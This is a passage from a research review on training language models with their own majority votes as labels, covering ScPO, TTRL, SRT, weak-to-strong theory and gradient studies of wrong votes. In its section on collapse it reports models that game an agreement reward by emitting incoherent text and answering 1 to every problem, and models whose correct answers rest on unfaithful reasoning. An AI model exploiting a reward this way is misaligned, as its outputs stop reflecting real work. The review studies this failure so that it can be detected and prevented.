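Each pair also has a weight, which is the difference in votes between its two answers divided by the number of samples. If six of eight samples answer 25 to the roommates problem and one answers 15, the weight is (6 − 1) / 8 = 0.625. A win of three votes to two would get a weight of only 0.125. Between rounds, the model also writes new questions based on the old ones, and the vote removes any that the model doesn't answer consistently.

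On GSM8K, Llama-3 8B's accuracy rose from 41.17% to 61.03% after one round and 63.91% after two. The same model trained on pairs sorted by gold answers reached 64.29%, which is five more correct answers on the test. On MATH, two rounds raised accuracy from 14.46% to 19.72%, compared with 20.32% using gold answers. (The paper's text attributes the 22.74-point gain on GSM8K to one round, but its table shows that it took two.) Prasad and colleagues did use gold answers on about 800 held-out questions per dataset to set thresholds and choose checkpoints, so a developer with no gold answers might do somewhat worse.

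ScPO's improvement seems to contradict the result of Yang and colleagues, whose strong model answered three fewer GSM8K questions correctly after DPO on pairs made entirely from its own samples. Much of the difference probably comes from the starting point. Their model had already been fine-tuned twice and scored 62.62%, whereas ScPO began with a model that had no training on the task and no examples in its prompt. ScPO's second round is a fairer comparison because it started from 61.03%. It still gained 2.88 points, or 38 questions, though that is far fewer than the 262 questions gained in the first round.

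The supervised term probably explains part of what remains. When Prasad and colleagues used the earlier method of fine-tuning the same model on voted solutions, with no rejected solutions, its GSM8K score rose by 12.36 points in one round, compared with 19.86 for ScPO. Imitating the majority solutions therefore achieved about 62% of ScPO's first-round gain, and plain DPO has no term that does this directly. Removing the vote weighting lowered ScPO's score by 2.5 points after the first round and 1.3 points after the second.

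The pairs also differ. Yang and colleagues chose the rejected solution at random from the minority, while ScPO chose the least common answer, which is less likely to be correct. ScPO also drew extra samples at high temperature, so it can form pairs for questions on which the first eight samples all agreed. The purely self-made weak-to-strong pairs leave those questions out. ScPO trained for ten passes over its data and could pick the best checkpoint, while the weak-to-strong scheme trained for only one pass. No experiment changes these factors one at a time, so the negative result may be due more to using plain DPO on an already fine-tuned model than to a general weakness of self-made pairs.

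### Renewing the labels at every step

When the vote is taken only once, the labels stay the same while the model improves. TTRL takes a new vote at each training step. The current model writes 64 solutions to a question, and 32 of them are used for training. Each of the 32 gets a reward of 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 if it doesn't. The training method, GRPO, compares each reward with the average for that question. If 20 of the 32 match, the average is 0.625, so a matching solution counts as +0.375 and any other as −0.625 before rescaling. Training then makes the matching solutions more likely and the others less likely.

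Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on 500 MATH questions. It fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%, on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. On another maths test, the average accuracy of a smaller Qwen model's single answers ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its original majority vote. Zuo and colleagues regard the accuracy of that original vote as the limit for traditional self-training. They attribute the model's gains beyond it to the renewed labels, which become more accurate as the model does.

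These numbers need some discounting, because the rise on AIME corresponds to only about eight problems and because Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gained 21 points on MATH from random rewards in experiments by Shao and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B's 15-point gain on the same 500 questions, from 48.6% to 63.7%, is better evidence that the votes mattered, because random rewards did little for that model.

Results by difficulty suggest that part of the gain comes from something other than better mathematics. Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on each of MATH's five levels. Accuracy rose by 45 percentage points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. They attribute the smaller gain to a lack of prior knowledge for the harder questions, but the model had started at nearly the same accuracy on both levels, 25.9% and 22.3%. After training without being given any correct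 answers, it solved 71% of the easiest problems, so it had presumably been failing many of them for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. Its average response to these problems shrank from 2,339 tokens (words or word fragments) to 624. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so the model may have learned to finish its answers before reaching it.

Zuo and colleagues also explain how training can work when the majority answer is usually wrong. On AIME, only 37% of the first majority answers were correct, yet 92% of the rewards matched those that gold answers would have given. When the majority answer is wrong, a solution with a different wrong answer still gets a reward of 0, as it should. The model's errors were so varied that its most common answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions, so most wrong solutions received the right reward.

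The 92% reward accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the model was right about 13% of the time. Giving every solution a reward of 0 would have been about 87% accurate and taught the model nothing. What the model learns depends on which solutions receive a reward of 1.

### What a vote adds

Suppose that a question has one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, and that each sample is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. With 11 samples, the majority is right with probability

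P = Σ C(11, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(11 − *k*), summed over *k* from 6 to 11

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* samples are correct. If *p* is 60%, P is about 75%. If *p* is 40%, P is about 25%. Voting amplifies whatever the model already tends to answer, in either direction.

So voting raises average accuracy only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong on most questions. If half the questions have *p* = 60% and half have *p* = 40%, both single answers and votes are right 50% of the time. If 70% of the questions have *p* = 60% and the rest have *p* = 40%, single answers are right 54% of the time and votes about 60%.

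Real maths problems have many possible wrong answers, which makes voting more useful. A correct answer that appears in 30% of samples wins if no wrong answer reaches 30%. This is how a model that solved about 13% of AIME problems with a single answer could solve 37% by majority vote. Whether voting works therefore depends on how often the model repeats the same wrong answer, rather than on its overall error rate.

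Training on the votes makes the amplification permanent. If a model learned to reproduce its majority answers perfectly, its single-answer accuracy on a question that started at 60% would rise to 75% after one round and about 97% after two. A question that started at 40% would fall to about 3% over the same two rounds. Continued self-training can therefore end in collapse, with the model certain of wrong answers. Prasad and colleagues found that the share of votes for the leading answer rose with each round of ScPO, but the accuracy of voting stopped improving after the first. On GSM8K, accuracy with an eight-sample vote fell from 71.49% to 71.11% in the second round, even though single-answer accuracy improved.

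But amplification on individual questions can't explain all of the improvement. If it did, a model's single answers would at best be as accurate as its original vote. On GSM8K test questions, which the model had not trained on, an eight-sample vote was right 51.80% of the time before training, and a single answer was right 61.03% of the time after ScPO's first round. Better formatting may account for some of that gain, since the starting model had no examples to follow. The rest requires the model to apply what it learned from one question to others.

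### Correct labels on neighbouring questions

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how this can happen for classification, where each question has one label from a fixed set. A teacher, such as a weak model or a simple rule, labels some of the questions and abstains on the rest. A student then learns to match the teacher's labels. Pseudo-label correction is when the student becomes more accurate than those labels, and coverage expansion is when it also does well on the questions the teacher didn't label.

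One of their examples uses two rules to label film reviews and similar texts. Texts containing "incredible" are labeled positive, those containing "horrible" are labeled negative, and the rest are skipped. A student model that only counts words can match these labels perfectly by looking for the same two words, but then it repeats the rules' errors and is useless on the texts they skip. A student that works from a pretrained representation of meaning treats similar texts alike. It corrects some of the rules' errors and can also label texts they skip. Both students train on the same labels, so the difference must come from their representations.

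The theory makes this precise with a notion of neighbours, which could be paraphrases of the same question. Let A be the correctly labelled questions and B the mislabelled ones. For any set U of mislabelled questions, N(U) contains all their neighbours. The pair satisfies (*c*, *q*)-expansion if

P(N(U) | A) > *c* · P(U | B) whenever P(U | B) > *q*

Any group of mislabelled questions that isn't too small must have neighbours that make up a large enough share of the correctly labelled questions. For coverage expansion, B is the set of unlabelled questions instead.

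Suppose there are 1,000 correctly labelled questions and 200 mislabelled ones, with *c* = 1 and *q* = 0.1, and the student copies the teacher's mistake on 50 of the 200, or a quarter of them. Expansion guarantees that more than 250 of the correctly labelled questions are neighbours of these 50. If the student answers neighbours alike, it would have to contradict more than 250 correct labels to match the 50 wrong ones. A student that minimizes disagreement with its labels therefore does better by answering the 50 correctly.

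Real models do not always give neighbours the same label, so Lang and colleagues only require the student to give most questions the same label as most of their neighbours. Under that condition, they prove upper bounds on the student's true error that depend on how often it disagrees with the teacher's labels, how much expansion there is and how consistently it labels neighbours. Earlier bounds either required strict consistency or could not show that the student corrects any of the teacher's mistakes. For the film-review rules, one earlier bound allowed an error of 4α(1 − α) on the labelled texts, where α is the share of wrong labels. At α = 10%, that bound is 36%, so the student could be far worse than its teacher. Researchers can also, in principle, check expansion on a finite dataset, and Lang and colleagues offer limited evidence that it holds on real text.

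*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this account and attributes expansion to overlap data points, which contain both an easy pattern that the weak model can use and a harder one that only the strong model can. The weak model uses the easy pattern to label some of these points correctly, and the strong model learns the harder pattern from them.

Two assumptions limit how far the theory applies to maths problems. It deals with a fixed set of labels rather than written solutions, and it assumes that the teacher mislabels fewer than half of the questions in each class. Gemma-2b's raw GSM8K solutions would far exceed that error limit, since about three quarters of them are wrong. The set that passed the agreement filter would be within the limit, with 12% wrong answers.

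In the roommates problem, expansion would fail if the weak model overlooked "twice" whenever the word appeared. The problem's neighbours would then have wrong labels too, and the student would have no correct labels on similar problems to learn from. If the weak model mislabelled only one "twice as many" problem and got most of its paraphrases right, the student could learn the right answer from the paraphrases.

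### Why unrelated errors cancel

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) reach a related conclusion about reinforcement learning in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, where they measure how training changes a model. They argue for studying questions together rather than one at a time, because each training step combines many questions to update one shared set of parameters. The effect of a wrong vote therefore depends on how it adds up with all the other votes.

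The calculation uses gradients. The gradient for one question is the direction in which its rewards push the model's parameters, and the batch update is the sum of these over all questions in the step. Write G_gold for the update under gold rewards and G_mv for the update under majority-vote rewards on the same samples. The two differ only through questions whose majority answer is wrong. The majority-vote update splits into two parts:

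G_mv = (1 − β) · G_gold + E

The shrinkage β is the share of the gold update that is lost when the model trains on the votes. It only shortens the step, much as a lower learning rate would. The misdirection E is at a right angle to the gold update, so it changes the direction of the step.

How much wrong votes misdirect training depends on whether their errors point the same way. Suppose 100 wrong votes each push the parameters by one unit. The pushes add up to 100 units if they all point in the same direction, but only about √100 = 10 units if their directions are unrelated, because they mostly cancel. The useful part of the gold gradients shares a direction, so it grows in proportion to the number of questions. Quadrupling the batch therefore quadruples the useful signal but only doubles the total from unrelated errors.

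In full, the size of the misdirection relative to the gold update is *R*, where

*R*² = ε · (*s*ₑ² / *s*_g²) · [1 + (ε*B* − 1)·ρₑ] / [1 + (*B* − 1)·ρ_g]

*B* is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share of them whose majority answer is wrong. The *s* terms are the typical sizes of the error and the gold gradient for a single question. The ρ terms measure how closely the errors, and separately the gold gradients, align across questions, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

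Suppose the error rate ε is 30%, the sizes are equal, and ρ_g is 0.02, which is close to the value measured for one of the models. If the errors are unrelated, *R* is 0.22 with 256 questions and 0.12 with 1,024. If the errors share a direction as strongly as the gold gradients do, the same error rate gives an *R* of 0.35 with 256 questions and 0.32 with 1,024, and *R* stays at or above 0.30 for any batch size.

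### Testing the explanation on five models

Wilson and colleagues compared majority-vote updates with gold updates in three Qwen and two Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between updates, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Even two gold updates differ if they come from different questions, with cosines between 0.37 and 0.84 depending on the model. So they split the questions into halves and tested whether a majority-vote update from one half was as similar to a gold update from the other half as the two halves' gold updates were to each other.

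A vote update was almost as similar to a gold update as two gold updates were to each other. For Qwen3-1.7B, the cosine was 0.834 between a vote update and a gold update and 0.842 between two gold updates. The largest difference was for Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.399 against 0.438. After a correction for the noise from using a finite number of questions, the estimated cosine was between 0.997 and 1.013 for every model. (Sampling error can push the estimate above 1.) The margins of error were wider for the Llama models, where the true value could be as low as 0.92 or 0.94.

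A model's answer to a question changes mostly because of training on the other questions in the batch. With 64 to 128 questions per batch, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. In Qwen3-4B's first training batch, the majority answer was wrong for 76 questions. The batch update was still set to raise the probability of a correct answer on 82% of them, because the other questions' influence outweighed that of the wrong label.

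In the most direct test, the researchers flipped 30% of the gold rewards at random, and the corrected cosine between the resulting update and the true gold update stayed at about 1. The measurement at 30% was too noisy to give a margin of error, but the result was the same at 5%, 10% and 20%. In theory, random flips at rate ε multiply the expected update by 1 − 2ε, so at 30% the expected update keeps its direction and 40% of its length.

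They then flipped the same share of labels by a rule that marked the longest correct responses as failures and the shortest incorrect ones as successes. The cosine fell to 0.77 with 10% flipped, 0.29 with 20% and −0.13 with 30%, where training would have moved the model slightly away from the gold direction. Random flips affect each question differently, but this rule favors shorter responses on all of them.

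In Qwen3-4B, majority-vote errors behaved like the random flips, sharing a direction across questions about as little as errors from a random reward did. A learned reward model, which scores responses by preferences learned in earlier training, fell measurably short of the gold direction, at 0.982, because it gives higher scores to the same kinds of response on every question. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of rewards that need no human judgement, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence.

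The main comparison favours majority voting because it leaves out questions on which all 16 samples were right or all were wrong, where gold rewards give no update. For Qwen3-4B, this removed 92 of 256 questions. Some of these must be questions that the model never solves but still gives a majority answer to, and on these, training on the vote can only reinforce a mistake. With all 256 included, the corrected cosine hardly changed (0.985), but misdirection on the actual batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75 of the gold update's size. The extra errors also seem unrelated to one another, but there are more of them to cancel.

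### Gold rewards still end ahead

Nearly identical training steps still produced different models. Wilson and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B on the same questions in the same order, one with majority-vote rewards and one with gold rewards. After 20 steps, they tested both on 500 MATH questions. Majority-vote rewards had raised single-answer accuracy by 23.7 points, about 90% of the 26.2-point gain from gold rewards. But accuracy with a vote over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority-vote rewards, compared with 84.5% with gold rewards, or about a quarter of the gain.

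Training on its votes mostly taught the model to give its usual answer more reliably, which fits the amplification account better than the equivalence of the updates might suggest. But the model also learned to correct some of its usual answers. Of 66 hard test problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong, 13 (about 20%) had a correct majority after training, while random variation between samples would explain around 7%. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have carried over from others.

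The remaining gap is unexplained. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not clearly close it, so individual steps pointing in the wrong direction are probably not the cause. Small errors may accumulate instead. Across nine consecutive checkpoints, errors from different steps were slightly aligned (an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the gold updates), and their sum grew a little faster than that of unrelated errors would. The training runs were short and used only one Qwen model.

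### From reinforcement learning to a single round of pairs

The second stage of the weak-to-strong scheme uses preference optimization on pairs that it builds once, so the result for reinforcement learning does not carry over automatically. It applies most directly to the first step of DPO. The model in training is then identical to its reference copy, and each pair pushes the parameters in the direction

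(β / 2) · [∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)]

where β is now DPO's constant rather than the shrinkage, and ∇ stands for the gradient. This is the same kind of push as in GRPO, with one solution rewarded and one penalized. If a false majority puts a wrong solution on the preferred side, the pair pushes in a wrong direction, and whether this matters again depends on whether other pairs push the same way.

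DPO and GRPO behave differently after the first step. Correctly labelled pairs tend to reinforce one another, so the model may learn to rank them as labelled sooner than it does the mislabelled pairs. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks against their labels, so the mislabelled pairs would then have a growing share of the influence on training. GRPO lacks this mechanism because it draws new samples and takes a new vote at each step.

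The labels also go out of date. Wilson and colleagues tested this by taking samples from the model at step 20 and relabelling them with the original model's majority answers. The old labels were almost as accurate as the current ones (33% of majorities were correct, compared with 35%), but they delivered only 63% of the gold update's useful component, while the current labels delivered 98%. A single pass over the pairs may change the model too little for this to matter much. It is a larger concern for ScPO, which makes ten passes over the same pairs in each round. Repeated passes also apply the same errors each time, so the repeats cannot cancel each other out.

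Pairs that reject the weak model's solutions also push the strong model away from the weak model's style. This happens even when the majority answer is wrong and the rejected solution is correct. Such errors therefore push in the same direction across questions, as the flips by length did, and a larger batch would not remove them. They might do no harm if writing less like the weak model also improves accuracy, but the argument about cancellation does not show that it does.

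Online DPO is an intermediate case, in which the model keeps producing new pairs as it trains. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies majority-vote pseudo-labels in this setting, citing as motivation the field's lack of a formal account of when such labels are reliable. For the offline scheme, a researcher could repeat the gradient comparison on the contrastive pairs themselves, assigning the chosen and rejected responses once by the strong model's vote and once by gold answers. Doing this separately for GSM8K and MATH would show whether false majorities on MATH, the harder dataset, are only more frequent or also more alike.

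## When does the model reinforce its own errors?

A false majority can grow stronger with each round of self-training. Suppose a model answers 15 to the roommates problem in 40% of its samples and gives the correct answer, 25, in 30%. Majority voting selects 15, so training makes that answer more likely. If each round doubles the odds of the majority answer, the share of samples answering 15 rises from 40% to 57%, then 73% and 84%, while the share of correct samples falls from 30% to 8%. A filter that requires 60% agreement would reject this question before training but accept it after two rounds. The model also becomes less likely to recover, since voting can only select an answer that appears among the samples. Over the three rounds, the probability that ten samples include no correct answer rises from 3% to 44%.

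### Confirmation bias in image classifiers

Researchers in image classification studied this problem before anyone trained language models on votes. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, call it confirmation bias, a term they take from earlier work. A network fits its own incorrect pseudo-labels, becomes more confident in them and then becomes harder to correct. In their method, the network trains on a small set of labelled images. It then assigns pseudo-labels to the remaining images, trains on all the images and replaces the pseudo-labels after each pass.

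The plain version of this method fitted its own errors. With 4,000 labelled images, its error rate was 11.40% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 48.54% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Arazo and colleagues then added mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images. A blend of 70% cat picture and 30% dog picture is labelled 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog, which makes the network less likely to become certain of either. The error rates fell to 7.16% and 41.80%. With only 500 labelled images, the error rate with mixup was still 32.10% on CIFAR-10, so Arazo and colleagues also put a minimum number of labelled images into every batch, since a batch of 100 would otherwise contain about one.

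Neither remedy transfers easily to the weak-to-strong setting, because two written solutions can't be blended and there are no gold answers to mix in. A third safeguard in the method is also hard to transfer. Early in training, when most predictions are wrong, a network tends to put every image into the same class. Arazo and colleagues penalize the network when its average prediction departs from the expected share of each class, which is 10% in CIFAR-10. Nobody knows what share of competition problems should have the answer 1, so a maths model has no such protection against giving every problem the same answer.

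### Labels fixed once and labels renewed during training

Whether errors compound depends largely on when the model votes. In the two weak-to-strong schemes, the strong model votes before training and then learns from the stored labels. If the majority answer to a question is wrong, the model learns a mistake, but that mistake cannot change the label of any other question. TTRL takes a new vote at every step, so a mistake learned from one question can affect the next vote, which can then reinforce it.

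Even when labels stay fixed, a model can become certain of a mistake if it trains on them many times. An experiment in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* indicates how much harm this does. The researchers replaced the gold answers to some of 2,048 questions with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, in effect creating false majorities. They then ran reinforcement learning for 496 steps of 64 questions, or about 15 passes through the set.

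When up to 30% of the answers were replaced with wrong ones, test scores mostly stayed close to those from clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains on maths and science with as many as 70% replaced. Llama models on the same subjects, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, did worse once half the answers were wrong. The questions given wrong answers were chosen at random, whereas wrong majority votes are probably concentrated on hard questions, so models may tolerate fewer errors from a real vote. Still, the results suggest that a model with a strong background in a subject can tolerate many errors that stay the same throughout training.

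### Early gains followed by collapse

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of compounding errors. At each step of its method, Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes 32 solutions to each of 16 questions. SRT then takes a new vote on each question and rewards the solutions that match the majority answer, as TTRL does.

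Shafayat and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of three question sets: 12,000 questions from MATH, 919 from the AIME competitions of 1983 to 2023, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection drawn mainly from a competition-training website. They tested each copy on recent AIME and AMC competitions and compared it with a model trained on gold answers.

At its best, SRT roughly doubled the original model's accuracy with all three training sets. With MATH and AIME, it matched the peak reached by training on gold answers. With DAPO, the two methods performed similarly at first, but SRT's accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while accuracy with gold answers kept rising gradually. SRT's peak with DAPO was about 75% of the final performance with gold answers. The early gains should be interpreted with some caution, since Shao and colleagues had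 found that random rewards also improve this model.

By step 1,200, the model responded to every prompt with incoherent text followed by the final answer 1. Training on MATH for more than two passes also led to a collapse. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, behaved similarly. It was stable on MATH, had mixed results on AIME and collapsed on DAPO.

At 16 questions per step, one pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps, so the decline began when the model had seen at most about half of the questions, and few if any twice. The habit must have spread from one question to another through the model's shared parameters, because repeated votes on the same question can't explain a decline this early. A push towards one answer on every question is a shared error, so it adds up, whereas unrelated errors can largely cancel out.

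### Why identical answers earn the full reward

The reward measures only agreement. Write p(a|x) for the probability that the model gives answer a to question x. With many samples, the average reward on that question approaches

R(x) = max over a of p(a|x)

which is the model's confidence. If the model gives the correct answer 70% of the time, it earns about 0.7. If it answers 1 every time, it earns 1. A model that always answers correctly would earn 1 as well, but on a hard question it is much easier to learn to repeat an answer than to solve the problem.

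A template answer can start a collapse even if it isn't the most common answer to every problem at first. When a model's answers to a hard problem vary widely, one that appears in only six of 32 samples may win the vote. If the same answer wins on several hard problems, each win makes the model more likely to give it on the others. This plausibly explains how the collapse starts, though Shafayat and colleagues did not trace it vote by vote.

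Once all 32 samples agree, their rewards are equal and the vote provides no signal for changing the model. SRT also included a small penalty for moving away from the original model, but this did not prevent the collapse. The text before the final answer could become incoherent because the reward depends only on that answer. The model's confidence, measured by agreement among its samples, was close to 100% even though its written reasoning had become almost random.

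*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical version of the same failure, in which a model answers 0 to every maths problem and majority voting rewards it. The paper proposes a reward that also depends on whether the intermediate steps already point towards the final answer. Llama 3.2 3B scored 51.2% on 500 MATH questions after training with this reward, compared with 51.8% after reinforcement learning on gold answers. But the reward still comes from the model's own probabilities, so a solution that confidently points towards a wrong answer from its first line could score well.

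*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* also reports that training on majority votes at first improved Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, but that the model collapsed towards a single output after about 500 steps. Among the models tested, only the maths-specialized Qwen model improved with voting. Rewarding models for how certain they were of each word led to collapse in every setting.

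### What prevents or delays the collapse?

Shafayat and colleagues tested several remedies on DAPO.

| Remedy | Gold answers needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the best score on a held-out 1% of DAPO | About 170 | Accuracy on other tests close to its peak |
| Store the original model's votes and train on those | None | Stable training, with accuracy comparable to SRT |
| Train on the third of questions that the original model solves most often | All of DAPO | No collapse in three passes |
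| Train on the third with the largest majorities | None | No collapse in three passes |

Early stopping works because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test, so a small labelled set was enough to find the peak. A developer without labels could track the share of samples that match the majority answer and the model's distance from its original behaviour, both of which rose suddenly when accuracy fell. However, these changes coincided with the collapse, so they may be more useful for discarding a damaged model than for stopping in time.

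Storing the votes removes the incentive to give the same answer to every question. If 3% of the stored labels are 1, a model that always answers 1 receives an average reward of 0.03. The comparable accuracy is surprising, because Zuo and colleagues credit renewed labels for much of TTRL's improvement, and Wilson and colleagues found that old labels gave a weaker training signal. Renewing the labels may help a model whose votes are mostly right and harm one whose votes are mostly wrong, in which case the better choice would depend on the questions.

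Training on easier questions gave the best results, with accuracy comparable to that of training with gold answers on all of DAPO. Selecting questions by majority size avoided collapse just as selecting them by gold answers did. Three passes over a third of the questions take about as many steps as one pass over all of them, so the comparison with the collapsed run is fair. The same subsets also kept Qwen3-14B-Base from collapsing.

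Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that self-training on the easy questions could still collapse with more training. The average reward on these questions quickly approached 1 and settled at around 0.9. They suggest that the model then had little left to learn from the votes, including how to exploit them.

A single run of either weak-to-strong scheme already includes two of these remedies, because it uses stored labels and its confidence threshold selects questions by the size of the majority. The kind of collapse seen on DAPO therefore seems unlikely. A developer who repeated the second stage many times, with a new vote each time, would lose much of that protection.

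### Are small question sets safer?

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared rewards based on voting with rewards based on the model's certainty. They argue that all these rewards sharpen the model's initial preferences, which helps when the answers it favours are mostly correct and harms it when they are not. In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell with every method. The timing depended mainly on the model's initial abilities and preferences, and much less on engineering choices. They propose using the training step at which a model collapses as a quick measure of how much it would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning.

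Small question sets were an exception. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on them avoided collapse even when all of the model's initial preferences were wrong. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it settled on one answer for nearly every problem, but the answers differed across problems and accuracy remained high. They suspect that with only a few problems, the model's answers to each soon agree and the votes stop changing it, while a large set keeps producing new disagreements.

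A small set is not always enough, though. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes a run with Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where the model's initial accuracy was 0.8%. Its majority answers were almost all wrong throughout. Agreement among the samples rose steadily towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. The loss of 0.8 points is tiny, but the rise in agreement directly shows the feedback loop, in which training on wrong majority answers makes the model produce them more often.

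All four training methods in that paper collapsed on this test, both with Qwen2.5-1.5B and with Llama 3.2 3B, which had started at 0.3%. The training was long, at 240 passes, which may partly explain the difference from the more reassuring results. A model that is almost never right also has very little to reinforce except mistakes.

### Wrong by habit or wrong by chance

The same paper distinguishes two reasons a majority answer can be wrong. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, which the paper calls population-majority bias. Or the most likely answer may be right, but an unlucky set of samples favours another. The paper calls this chance element finite-rollout variation, where a rollout is one sampled solution.

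For a question with two possible answers, let ρ be the probability that a single sample is correct and m the number of samples. The probability V that the sampled majority differs from the model's most likely answer is at most

V ≤ exp(−2m · (ρ − ½)²)

With m = 33 samples and ρ at 70%, the most likely answer is correct and the vote is wrong at most 7% of the time. If ρ is 30%, the most likely answer is wrong, and the vote is wrong at least 93% of the time. With 101 samples, these limits become 0.03% and 99.97%. More samples therefore make wrong labels rarer when ρ is 70%, but they also make correct labels rarer when ρ is 30%.

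A 70% majority of the model's votes looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so telling these two questions apart would require outside evidence, such as a calculation run in code. The paper also proves an upper bound on the error of a model trained on such labels. One term in the bound is the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is wrong, and adding samples or questions doesn't reduce it. On MATH, this share could be large, because many of the answers selected in the first weak-to-strong stage were wrong. The bound describes a worst case, so it is consistent with the finding that unrelated errors largely cancel in practice.

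### A method for uncertain majorities

Since the model cannot detect its own systematic mistakes, the paper focuses on random ones. Its method, PC-Dr.DPO, repeatedly samples solutions, builds contrastive pairs and trains on them with a modified DPO loss. It updates more cautiously when the samples for a question disagree widely.

Let κ be the share of samples that give the most common answer, and ν the probability, according to the current model, that a pair's preferred solution really is the better one. Within each question, a pair's weight is proportional to

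ν^(1/β), with β = 2κ

Suppose a question has two pairs, with ν at 0.8 and 0.4. If κ is 75%, the weights are 61% and 39%. If κ is 25%, they are 80% and 20%. Lowering κ from 75% to 25% thus puts more weight on the pair that the model already ranks as labelled. Such pairs produce smaller changes, so the upper limit on the update's size falls by about 21%.

The effect has to build up within each round of training, because the reference copy in the DPO loss is the same model that just generated the samples. ν therefore starts at 0.5 for every pair, and all the weights are equal until training changes the model. More importantly, a confident false majority has a high κ, so it receives almost no extra caution.

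The method also usually replaces the simple vote with a score that favours answers whose solutions became more likely in the latest update. When all samples for a question agree, it stores their solutions, and it trains on these if a later majority gives a different answer. This can stop a model from forgetting what it had learned, but it could also preserve an early unanimous mistake. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on 500 MATH questions was 58.4% with the stored solutions and 56.3% without them.

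The paper reports that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test, with 18 wins, four ties and two cases in which every method collapsed. The largest differences came from the maths section of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. TTRL reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy there from 39.5% to 10.9%, while PC-Dr.DPO raised it to 45.3%. The section has 1,351 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers scored the final model in each run, so a late collapse counted against a method, as it would for a developer who did not know when to stop training.

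It is harder to say how much of this comes from the reweighting. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy, in percent, when parts of the method were varied, along with TTRL's results.

| Method | AMC | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.3 | 63.5 |
| TTRL | 44.8 | 70.9 |
| PC-Dr.DPO with the same β for every question | 42.0 | 72.3 |
| PC-Dr.DPO with a simple vote | 44.6 | 71.4 |
| Full PC-Dr.DPO | 45.8 | 73.3 |

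Adjusting β for each question added 3.8 points on AMC and 1.0 on MATH. The AMC test has only 83 problems, so the gain there is about three problems. With a simple vote, the method did about as well as TTRL on both tests. The reweighting may help, but these results do not show that it accounts for most of the advantage.

### Why some models learn and others memorize

A model's background seems to matter at least as much as the details of the reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* compared Qwen and Llama models trained with very few questions, partly wrong answers, or rewards derived from their own outputs. The main sign of trouble was a training reward that reached its maximum too quickly.

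Trained on only eight maths questions with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to come within 1% of its highest training reward. By then, its accuracy on 500 MATH test questions had risen by 29.7 points. Llama 3.2 3B learned the training questions faster, coming within 1% of its own highest reward in 55 steps, but its test accuracy rose by only 10.8 points.

The difference between the Llama and Qwen models lay in what the paper calls reasoning faithfulness, which is whether the written steps support the final answer. Another language model judged this for each solution. On maths questions, many of Llama's correct answers came after steps that did not justify them, which suggests that it had memorized the answers. Too little exploration does not explain the difference, because Llama's solutions were more varied than Qwen's.

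Faithfulness alone did not perfectly predict how well a model generalized. On science questions, all the models scored highly on faithfulness, but some still generalized better than others. The best predictor across subjects was the variety of a model's faithful solutions. This finding rests on a small number of models and on another model's judgement, so it supports using the measure as a diagnostic more than it supports a general law.

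The researchers then tested whether they could prepare a Llama model to learn from weak rewards. They first pretrained some copies of Llama 3.2 3B further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned all the copies on about 43,500 maths problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions. Finally, they trained every copy with reinforcement learning under the three weak conditions.

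Fine-tuning on reasoning traces made the solutions more faithful and slowed the rise of the training reward. It was also the only kind of fine-tuning that led to substantial gains with eight questions or with majority votes, but it was not enough on its own when 70% of the answers were wrong. The further pretraining increased the gains, and combining the two worked best under all three conditions. Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model did not improve under any of them.

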